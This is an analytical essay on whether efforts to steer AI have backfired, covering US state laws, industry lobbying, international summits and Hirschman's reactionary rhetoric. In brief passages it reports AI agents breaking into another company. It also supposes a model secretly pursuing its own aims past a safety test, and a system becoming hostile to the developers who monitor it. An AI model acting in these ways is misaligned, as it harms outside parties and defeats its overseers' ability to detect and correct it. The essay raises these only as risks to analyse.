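| Model that poses an unreasonable risk | Do not release it | No ban | No ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Must be possible | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
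| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two laws that passed require developers to disclose dangers, but not to hold back a dangerous model. Their strongest provision requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. The fines are also small for a company like OpenAI, whose revenue of roughly $70 billion a year comes to $1 million every eight minutes.

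SB 1047 was vetoed, but it almost certainly led to SB 53. The same senator wrote both bills, and the veto prompted the expert report that shaped SB 53. This evidence of cause is much stronger than any for the pause letter. It is less clear how much SB 53 changed, because the leading developers had already published frameworks. The law probably matters most for companies that would otherwise have dropped their frameworks or never written one. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which a company's voluntary policy could not guarantee.

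Legislators in other states have also taken up AI, including through SB 315 in Illinois. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required safety protocols and incident reports, but he plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The industry's money

In August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds that wants light federal rules. The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The donors were copying the cryptocurrency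 industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones.

Bores was their best-known target. Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a rival group whose donors include Anthropic and Amodei, spent $15 million supporting him, almost twice as much, which made his loss an expensive failure for people who wanted stricter rules. His defeat is the clearest case of backlash against a state AI law, and other legislators could reasonably take it as a warning.

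The November elections went better for them. Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, but many of its candidates held safe seats. The candidate it spent the most on in the general election, Darline Graham, lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI funds lost.

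Both networks had largely withdrawn from close contests by then. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a change of tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Sledge's figures, as reported by HR NEWS, are $50.7 million spent in the primaries and only 5 per cent of direct spending in contested general-election races. Politicians evidently found the industry's support embarrassing, which its founders had not planned for.

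Campaigners against catastrophic risk can take only part of the credit for the defeat of the AI industry's candidates in the 2026 midterms. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger over data centres. HR NEWS attributes that anger more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. The Democrats also won both houses of Congress in a large national swing, so some of the industry's candidates would have lost whatever voters thought of AI.

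### Attempts to override the states

Many AI companies would prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws (pre-emption). They have reasons beyond avoiding regulation. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, points out that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about growth.

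Opponents have blocked or weakened most of the attempts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main moves has been a statute.

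Congress could pass a law that preempts state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which became the FRONTIER Act in July. The proposal would cover developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover much the same subjects. Fiefia objected to the length of the preemption, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

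After the election, the bill began to move in the other direction. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a "floor" that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto a bill he disliked. On 22 November, the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks but leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

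Colorado is the main example of a state that retreated. In 2024 it passed a broad law to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have hastened this, but Polis was not simply giving in to them, since he had already supported a federal moratorium in 2025.

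The industry would probably have organised against regulation even if nobody had proposed SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, many of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the cryptocurrency industry had already shown how to build a political fund. The laws on frontier AI gave the lobby specific legislation to oppose and a politician, Bores, to campaign against. The lobby has so far failed to get these laws repealed, although it may have persuaded governors to sign weaker versions.

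### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

International efforts started with more agreement than the state laws but have produced fewer duties. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to cooperate on AI safety. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and several other countries followed. At the second summit, in Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

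By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the focus had moved away from safety. France called it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce more than €100 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Britain soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name and told the institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Kraus found that "safety" did not appear in the G7 countries' AI statement that June, although the G7 had written a detailed code of conduct on AI risks in 2023. India called the next summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

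Trump's return to office explains some of this, but Kraus points out that France had changed its position a year before his election. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models, which France itself had proposed. Between the proposal and the reversal, investors put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI start-up. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. This largely fits the futility claim, since the government favoured strict rules until it had a competitor of its own to protect.

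The rules survived in the final Act, which came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks. But in July 2026, the EU postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delay mainly affected rules on how businesses use AI, not rules on how frontier developers build it. The EU remains the best example of a large government that has imposed duties on frontier developers even though they have rivals elsewhere.

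The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

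Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had spoken more generally about keeping AI under human control. If Bessent is right, this goes further than President Biden's agreement with Xi, which concerned nuclear weapons. But nobody has announced a way to check it. Trump also told other leaders at the same summit that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

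An incident channel could still stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it gives neither side reason to believe the other is holding back.

### Are governments taking over the race?

Landau-Taylor expects the campaign for regulation to backfire on a larger scale. He argues that if activists convince the American government that AI is decisive for humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to companies, it will push AI research for military purposes, as he says it has done with every important technology for a century, rather than regulate AI to a halt. The same researchers would then work in military laboratories, much as people who worried about AI went to work for OpenAI.

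American officials talk as though they are in a race. According to Axios, Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". In late 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that outperforms people at every task. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission to build AI for research using the government's laboratories and scientific data, in an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. By then, the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. NATO's plan for new technologies refers to winning an "adoption race" and accepts some extra risk to do so.

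These programmes are still small compared with the industry. A $200 million contract would equal about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's current annual revenue, even if the department spent it all in one year. Private companies decide which models to build and pay for most of the work, while the government buys their products and speeds up permits for their data centres. This government support makes the race faster, but it falls short of the military takeover that Landau-Taylor described.

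Washington also hasn't always acted as though losing to China were the worst possible outcome. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. None had shipped by then, and both parties in Congress now want tighter limits. A government preparing for an all-out race would hardly have approved those sales to its main rival, so commercial interests still strongly influence its decisions.

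The causal part of the prediction is even weaker. In 2017, long before the pause letter, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. Kraus attributes more recent enthusiasm to ChatGPT's success, industry lobbying and the shock of a strong Chinese model from DeepSeek in January 2025. The officials most eager to race, such as Vance, tend to dismiss safety warnings. They may have absorbed the campaigners' message that AI will be immensely powerful without the part about danger, but they could also have learned about AI's power from the companies, which have good reason to advertise it.

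Persuasion has also led governments to do things other than race to build AI. Britain's first £100 million for frontier AI went to the body that became its testing institute, rather than to a national model. In November 2026, US House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write AI bills and respond to serious incidents. Its stated aims include preserving American leadership, so it could support either restraint or acceleration.

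Landau-Taylor has another objection to campaigns for delay, which would apply even if governments stayed out of the race. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so postponing powerful AI by five or ten years would leave a worse government to deal with it. He would rather improve institutions generally than try to time AI's arrival. His warning against assuming that time helps by itself is reasonable, but institutions can decline overall and still make progress on a particular problem. Since 2022, the United States has gained an institute for testing frontier models and state law requiring their developers to report serious incidents.

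## How much should past failures count against the next attempt?

Landau-Taylor expects campaigns aimed at governments to backfire because, in his view, earlier campaigns aimed at technologists did. Critics of reform have reasoned in similar ways for two centuries. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) collected their arguments against equal civil rights, the spread of the vote and the welfare state in Western countries. He found that they kept making the same few claims. According to the perversity thesis, an attempt to push society in some direction results in its "moving all right, but in the opposite direction". For example, opponents of England's Poor Laws said that relief encouraged idleness and so produced more poverty. According to the futility thesis, reforms change only the surface of society and leave its deeper structures intact.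 These are general forms of the backfire claim and the futility claim about AI.

Hirschman noticed that a reform can't both make things much worse and have no effect, and he thought this was why different critics usually made those two arguments. The worst failed interventions in AI are therefore evidence against the claim that intervention is futile, because they show that a few people could change AI's course.

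Landau-Taylor comes close to making both arguments in one essay. He warns that campaigners will once again accelerate AI, but also says that regulation would just move the same research from companies to the government. Both could be true only if the government did the research faster than the companies would have.

Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, points out that "this will have no important consequences" is a much weaker reason not to act than "this will do harm". Someone who accepts only the futility claim might still support an effort that takes few resources and has a small chance of working, but someone who accepts the backfire claim should oppose even an effort that takes none.

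### Does competition amplify some efforts and absorb others?

A critic can answer Hirschman that the two claims are about different efforts. Competition amplifies a push towards speed, because rivals have to match any company that gains an advantage, but it undoes a push towards caution, because a company that complies loses ground to rivals that carry on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes something like this among states, arguing that each country's sprint for advantage leaves all of them more vulnerable. On this view, a critic can consistently claim that founding OpenAI did lasting harm and that the 2023 pause letter did nothing.

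The reply fits some pushes towards speed, such as ChatGPT, which drew Google and Meta into the race. But GPT-3 was also a push towards speed, and most of OpenAI's rivals did little in response for two and a half years. Competition amplified ChatGPT much more because rivals could see customers using it.

Efforts to encourage caution have an equally mixed record. The pause letter fits the reply, and so does Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022, which left the market to ChatGPT. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe another setback. President Trump began his second term by rescinding an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information, and six months later the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race". But an election came between the two orders, so the change of party may explain the reversal just as well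 as competition does. Other cautious efforts have lasted. California's SB 53 and the European duties on general-purpose models remain in force even though developers elsewhere don't face them. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 and still had a leading model afterwards.

Competition can even spread safety work. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies a powerful incentive to build better alignment tools. For example, safety researchers developed training on human feedback, and nearly every company with a chatbot now uses it or something similar. Critics also use it as one of their main examples of a safety effort that accelerated AI. It is hard to say whether it pushed AI towards speed or caution, but it certainly gave an advantage to the companies that used it.

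A better version of the reply is therefore that competition spreads whatever gives a company an advantage and wears away whatever puts it at a disadvantage, unless a law or agreement imposes the same burden on its rivals. This fits the cases better, but it changes the forecast. The efforts that critics blame for the race mostly gave a developer something it could use, such as money, skilled staff, a training method or evidence that larger models would work. A law that requires audits gives a developer much less that it can use. If the revised reply is right, such a law is more likely to weaken over time than to speed up AI, so the damage done by founding a company is poor evidence that the law would be similarly damaging.

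An effort that achieves nothing can still do harm if it takes the place of a better one. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) discusses a version of this argument about nudges, small changes such as reminders and default options that steer people without forcing them. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein believe that nudges usually achieve little and draw support away from larger reforms. Governor Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047 when he said it could give the public a false sense of security.

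The White House accord is the most likely example in AI, because legislators could treat the companies' voluntary promises as a reason not to pass a law. Trahan still proposed a stronger federal bill, but it is hard to rule out that the accord discouraged other bills, because there would be no record of bills that were never written.

### The inference from the record

Critics who use past failures to argue against the next attempt need something like this argument:

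- Premise 1: Past efforts to make AI turn out well often did harm.
- Premise 2: The next effort will resemble them.
- Conclusion: The next effort will probably do harm.

Even if past efforts often did harm, they may still have helped more often than not, so the premises don't show that the next effort will probably do harm. Showing that would require counting the efforts that helped and those that did harm, and it is surprisingly hard to decide which are which.

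*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, makes a short case for Premise 1. He says that people who were right to fear AI invented training on human feedback, worked out the scaling laws that made large investments less risky, and founded Anthropic. He compares them with scientists who knew that viruses were dangerous and whose experiments, he thinks, plausibly caused the COVID-19 pandemic. (The origin of the pandemic is still disputed.) But he concedes that all of this might have happened anyway.

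An effort made no difference to the AI race if others would have done the same thing at the same time, so it should count as neither a success nor a failure. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic may be such a case, but GPT-3 probably isn't. The same test has to apply to apparent successes. If a company would have protected its models from theft anyway to guard its profits, safety campaigners can't claim credit for that protection.

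A reputation for failure can also be mistaken. In 1936, Colombia passed Law 200, a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had done the opposite, because landowners evicted their tenants before the law could help them. The economist Albert Hirschman grew suspicious because conservatives and radicals alike repeated this so automatically. He reviewed the historical evidence and concluded that the law had achieved several useful things and did not deserve its reputation. He later coined the word "fracasomania" for this readiness to see failure.

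Some claims about AI have a similar weakness, such as that the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led directly to OpenAI. But the founders' emails support the broader charge that fear of AI was part of why they started the company, so reputation isn't the only evidence for Premise 1.

Hirschman suspected that people enjoy finding perverse effects because it makes them feel more perceptive than the reformers. Sunstein suggests a related explanation, that people more readily believe what they want to be true. This could lead an investor who dislikes regulation to believe that safety campaigns backfire, or a safety researcher to believe that the next grant will work. Dunn points out that a bias toward hope is no better in reasoning than a bias toward despair.

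#### What people notice

A list of well-known efforts will tend to leave out some of the successes, particularly those of safeguards, because prevented harm is less visible than something like OpenAI's products. When a cyberattack never happens because a model refused to help with it, for example, people can't see that anything was prevented.

Some harms are also hard to see. If an intervention makes AI arrive two years early, nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can see when AI would otherwise have arrived. Critics can see the company, but they have to infer that it sped up AI. People in the field also have reasons to advertise their successes, since their jobs and grants may depend on them. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an insider's quick review of how the field's plans had turned out, counts it as encouraging that government testing institutes and most companies' safety teams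 still exist. These groups may well be useful, but their survival doesn't in itself reduce risk, so a careful count of successes would include only what they had changed.

Sunstein wants researchers to settle arguments about perversity and futility by testing, and for nudges they often can. Some studies find large effects, others find small ones or none, and a few nudges backfire. For instance, two legal scholars have argued that automatically enrolling workers in pension plans can reduce total saving. More people join, but if the default contribution is only 3 per cent of pay, some save less than they would have chosen to. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing workers under different plans. They can't test the effect of founding OpenAI this way, because they have no comparison case in which its founders stayed at their old jobs.

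#### Several failures with one cause

The usual list of harmful efforts includes OpenAI's founding, Open Philanthropy's grant, training on human feedback, the scaling of GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic. The first four all involved OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from there. If Altman and Musk had never started OpenAI, most of this list would not exist in its present form, so treating each item as an independent failure overcounts the failures.

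### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much these choices matter. Suppose people have made ten efforts to improve the outcome of AI, of which four helped and six did harm. Let p be the unknown rate at which efforts of this kind help. Someone who starts with no view about p might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If h independent efforts have helped and k have done harm, the chance that the next one helps is then

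(h + 1)/(h + k + 2).

Four helpful and six harmful efforts give a 5/12 chance, or about 42 per cent, that the next effort will help. If the six harms had only two independent causes, it makes sense to count them as two, and the chance rises to 5/8, or about 63 per cent. This changes the conclusion from "probably harmful" to "probably helpful" without any new evidence about what the ten efforts did.

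The size of the effects matters too. Suppose each benefit is worth 1 and each harm is worth −3. An effort that helps with probability p and otherwise does harm then has an expected value of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. At p = 5/8, this is −0.5, so the next effort would have a negative expected value even though it would probably help.

| How the record is counted | Helped | Harmed | Chance that the next effort helps | Expected value if harms are three times as large |
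|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each effort separately | 4 | 6 | 42% | −1.33 |
| The harms had two causes | 4 | 2 | 63% | −0.50 |
| The harms had two causes and the benefits had one | 1 | 2 | 40% | −1.40 |
| Each effort separately, plus four successes nobody noticed | 8 | 6 | 56% | −0.75 |
| The harms had two causes, one of which cannot recur | 4 | 1 | 71% | −0.14 |

Defenders of past efforts tend to group the failures together, but they should group the successes too. If all four benefits came from one unusually good organisation, the estimated chance of success falls back to 40 per cent, which is almost the same as the estimate with no grouping at all.

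Mistakes about which efforts helped don't necessarily favour the defenders either. If each of the ten original verdicts has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, whether it was success or failure, the next effort has about a 39 per cent chance of helping, close to the original figure. Uncertainty about the past changes the forecast much only if the verdicts are little better than guesses or the errors mostly go in one direction, as they would if people overlooked successes more often than failures.

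The starting point also matters, because ten cases aren't many. Hirschman thought that perverse effects were much rarer than critics claimed, and that side effects more often cancel only part of the benefit. Compulsory seat belts, for example, may make some drivers less careful, but they are unlikely to increase the total number of deaths. Suppose someone has studied ten ordinary reforms, found that eight helped, and thinks that AI efforts are of the same kind. Adding these reforms to the original ten cases gives 12 helpful and 8 harmful, and a 59 per cent chance that the next one helps. A critic would object that ordinary reforms don't take place during a race.

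If harms are three times as large as benefits, an effort needs a better than 75 per cent chance of helping to be worthwhile, and none of the counts in the table gives a chance that high. The relative size of the harms therefore matters at least as much as their number. In the second row, where the chance of helping is 5/8, the next effort is worthwhile if a harm is less than about 1.7 times as large as a benefit. Nobody knows this ratio for AI. Starting a race between the world's richest companies probably mattered much more than publishing a disappointing open letter, but preventing one catastrophe could outweigh many failures.

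### Will the next attempt resemble the last ones?

Some past harms can't happen again in the same form. OpenAI's founders helped start the commercial race in language models, but the next group of worried people can't start it again because it is already under way. henryaj thinks the damage was real and that there is no way back. The founding of OpenAI still counts when people judge its founders, but it should count for less in a forecast of what the next grant or law will do. In the last row of the table, setting aside one unrepeatable cause raises the chance of success to 71 per cent.

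The argument that past harms can't recur has limits. Nobody can start the race between American companies again, but someone could still turn a fairly loose contest between governments into an all-out one, so whether a harm can recur depends on how broadly one describes it. Some benefits can't recur either. The first company to publish a frontier safety framework gave the others something to copy, and the twentieth to publish one will not have the same effect.

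If a shared cause of past failures is still operating, the record can also count more heavily against some future efforts. Suppose five of the six harmful efforts in the example, but only one of the four helpful ones, involved building or funding frontier AI. The chance that another effort of this kind helps is then 2/8, or 25 per cent, rather than the overall 42 per cent. For any other kind of effort, with three past successes and one failure, it is 4/6, or about 67 per cent.

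People can abuse this sort of division, because they can always find some difference between the next attempt and the last. A new leader or a larger budget matters only if it changes how the harm came about. Small groups of cases also give weak evidence, and the figure of 67 per cent rests on four cases. Still, the distinction between helping to build frontier AI and trying to restrain it is relevant, because the main charge against past efforts is that they strengthened the companies building it.

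Restraint could backfire in a different way. Landau-Taylor compares people who fear AI with environmentalists who, he says, caused companies to build coal plants by opposing nuclear power. The environmentalists blocked a technology rather than developing it themselves, and people turned to one that polluted more. Similarly, an AI law might hold back careful developers while careless ones elsewhere carried on.

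In McLean (2024), *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, Ben Cottier supported research on governing computing power but conceded that regulation could slow careful countries relative to reckless ones, letting a reckless country develop human-level AI first. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for a law that restrains developers than the founding of OpenAI is. The frontier AI laws passed so far require too little to properly test whether regulation shifts development to other countries, since a company gains almost nothing by moving abroad to avoid publishing a safety plan.

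### What would show that people have learned?

Hirschman gave a general reason to expect improvement. Governments mostly make policy in small, repeated steps, so officials have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. Parts of AI governance work like this. Legislators amend bills each year, and companies revise their safety frameworks. Founding a company is harder to reverse, because it soon has employees, customers and shareholders who want it to continue.

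People who have learned from a failure can name the error, have changed their method to address it, and eventually get better results. Safety experts have named many errors, which is the easiest of the three.

McLean conducted his interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked about big mistakes the AI safety community had made or was making. The answers included:

| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
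|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with outsiders | 6 |
| Helping to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose existence is probably bad | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |

Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, the research organisation that published the interviews, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Daniel Filan suggested that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong. These admissions are useful because both men work in the field and have no obvious reason to make it look bad.

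The interviews can't show how common such views are. McLean chose people partly for their variety and seniority, and all of them took the danger from AI seriously. He couldn't find anyone available from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised. The numbers are also minimums, since he didn't raise every subject with everyone. Five experts thought the companies' existence was probably bad, but the other 12 didn't necessarily disagree.

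The experts also drew conflicting lessons. Four thought that some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views, while David Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention. One expert supported a pause. Some of the errors on this list can't be corrected without committing others.

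#### The change of strategy after 2022

There is good evidence that methods have changed. According to Landau-Taylor, from 2015 leading effective altruists invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences. In 2022, prominent people who feared AI began criticising the laboratories in public, and helping them recruit became controversial, though it didn't stop. McLean notes that most people in the field had long treated policy as a dead end, but by the time of his interviews many people were working on it. Three of his interviewees said the field had underestimated public support and legislation.

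The timing makes it hard to tell how much of this was learning. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and politicians who would once have ignored a warning about AI became willing to listen. People might have turned to policy then even if they thought their earlier work had succeeded. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended MIRI's abstract research in a similar way. He said that when MIRI did much of it, nobody had highly capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best option. If he is right, the later move to experiments reflects better tools and doesn't prove that the old method was a mistake.

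Landau-Taylor argues that the method hasn't really changed, because campaigners are still "raising awareness" of AI's power, only now among legislators. He is right that much of the message is the same, but legislators can act on it in ways that founders can't. A founder who became convinced in 2015 could start a laboratory within months. A legislator can call for a national AI programme, but can also write a law that competing laboratories have to obey. His prediction that governments will join the race would look much stronger if a government launched a very large programme and the officials who planned it said that safety campaigners had persuaded them.

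Another part of the old strategy has barely changed. *Have we already lost?* counts Anthropic's success in keeping up with OpenAI as a new reason for optimism, because plans that depend on Anthropic having some of the best models now look more realistic. Its author had also become more pessimistic about the field's 2024 plan, as another part of the series explains. To the five experts who thought the leading companies' existence was probably bad, a stronger Anthropic might look like a continuation of the old mistake. People who disagree about whether this part of the strategy was a mistake will also disagree about whether anyone has learned from it.

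#### Better results

METR's work at Anthropic may be the clearest improvement. Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat at OpenAI left little public evidence of influence, whereas METR told the public that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. In his interview, Gleave had called for more people independent of the companies and willing to criticise them, and METR's arrangement partly meets that need. Nobody has shown that METR designed it in response to the OpenAI grant, and Anthropic still kept much of the evidence private. But the method addresses a known weakness and has given outsiders information they would not otherwise have had.

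The record in California is more ambiguous. Senator Wiener evidently learned from the veto of SB 1047 how to pass a bill, but he got SB 53 into law partly by giving up the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The weaker law is too new for anyone to know how much risk it removes, so we can't yet tell whether that was a better result.

Landau-Taylor himself describes a case where people noticed a failure. The community around Yudkowsky once hoped that training in clear thinking would make its members exceptionally competent, and set up the Center for Applied Rationality to develop the techniques. By his account, the training didn't deliver, and by about 2017 the community had largely dropped its grander claims. This shows that at least some of these people can give up a belief when the evidence goes against it, though they didn't find a better way to reach the original goal.

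Early signs of success can mislead too. In early 2026, *Have we already lost?* described two developments as encouraging: practical, trial-and-error safety methods had worked on stronger models than some people had expected, and AI systems had not sabotaged the laboratories' work. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Attacking an outside company isn't the same as sabotaging the laboratory that built them, but anyone who had judged the methods a success in spring would have had to reconsider by August.

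#### Learning the wrong lesson

People can also take a past failure too seriously. By the 1830s, many influential people in England believed that the Poor Laws had increased poverty by making relief too attractive. To remove any such effect, Parliament passed a law in 1834 that made the workhouse the only form of relief. Critics said the law would separate the poor from their families and force them to wear special clothing. According to Hirschman, it provoked demonstrations and riots, and the experience was so bad that the argument that relief increased poverty was discredited for a long time.

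Ajeya Cotra described a much milder case in her interview with McLean. Some safety researchers, including people at MIRI, stopped publishing their findings because they feared they would help companies build more capable AI or attract more investment to it. This was a reasonable response to that danger, but Cotra thought they had become too secretive, because research that few outsiders see gets little criticism and its mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected.

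## How can anyone act well when an effort may help or harm?

The safety researchers who stopped publishing risked doing harm either way. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks nearly all work on AI is like this. In an October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-chosen safety project was about 60 per cent likely to do good, or more like 51 per cent. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even. He expects the odds would look closer to even the more we learned about everything that bears on the question. He is still excited to work on AI safety, and accepts that his career may end up doing more harm than good.

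He didn't get this figure by counting past efforts, and he was judging actions by their effect on the next several billion years. Wiblin suggested that over 20 to 50 years, work on alignment, security and interpretability might be 60 per cent likely to help if it had any effect, though he thought most of it would have none. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that a smaller scope makes such odds more reasonable.

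### Three ways that safety work could do harm

Following up on Karnofsky's remark, another writer published a list of ways AI safety work could do net harm, including speeding up AI, bad regulation, and campaigns that turn people against the cause. Three other items on the list show how a project can achieve its goals and still make things worse.

An effort can do harm by creating a false sense of security. Suppose researchers develop a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and it works on every model they try. A company relies on the test to release a much stronger model, a regulator accepts the result, and funders move on to other problems. If the test fails on the stronger model, nobody has a second method ready. Karnofsky adds that the successful project may have drawn researchers away from an approach that would have worked. Publishing the conditions under which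 a test fails would reduce this danger, but companies have little reason to do so.

Safety research could also help a person seize power. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that always obey their owner could do much of that work. A method that makes AI follow instructions could therefore reduce the danger from AI with its own aims but increase the danger from ambitious humans. Karnofsky worries that a human ruler might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately. Developers could train models to refuse certain orders no matter who gives them, but then nobody would have complete control of the models.

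The list also suggests that attempts to control AI could antagonise it. Language models learn from human writing, and a powerful future system might behave much like a human character. If its developers constantly restricted and monitored it, it might come to see them as oppressors, and measures meant to guard against a hostile system would then help to create one. This is the most speculative of the three possibilities, because it depends on how future systems work. A developer that stopped monitoring its models to avoid this problem would lose a good way of noticing whether they had become hostile.

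In each case, the harm depends on more conditions than the benefit does, which is some reason to think the harm is less likely. But there are many such ways to cause harm, and people have probably not thought of all of them.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers worried about unpredictable consequences long before anyone applied the problem to AI. Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that only some of these worries are harmless.

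If you help an old lady across the road, you both reach every later place at a slightly different time, and you delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. So you change who is born, and those people will do much more good or harm than you did by helping her. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If there were 10,000 of them, all the same size and each equally likely to be good or bad, their total would on average be about 80 times the size of a single effect, and it could be either good or bad.

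Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it shouldn't stop you from helping. Your help might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might your refusal, and you have no more reason to expect one than the other. The two possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value of helping, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The actual effects won't cancel, but you can still reasonably decide based on what you can foresee.

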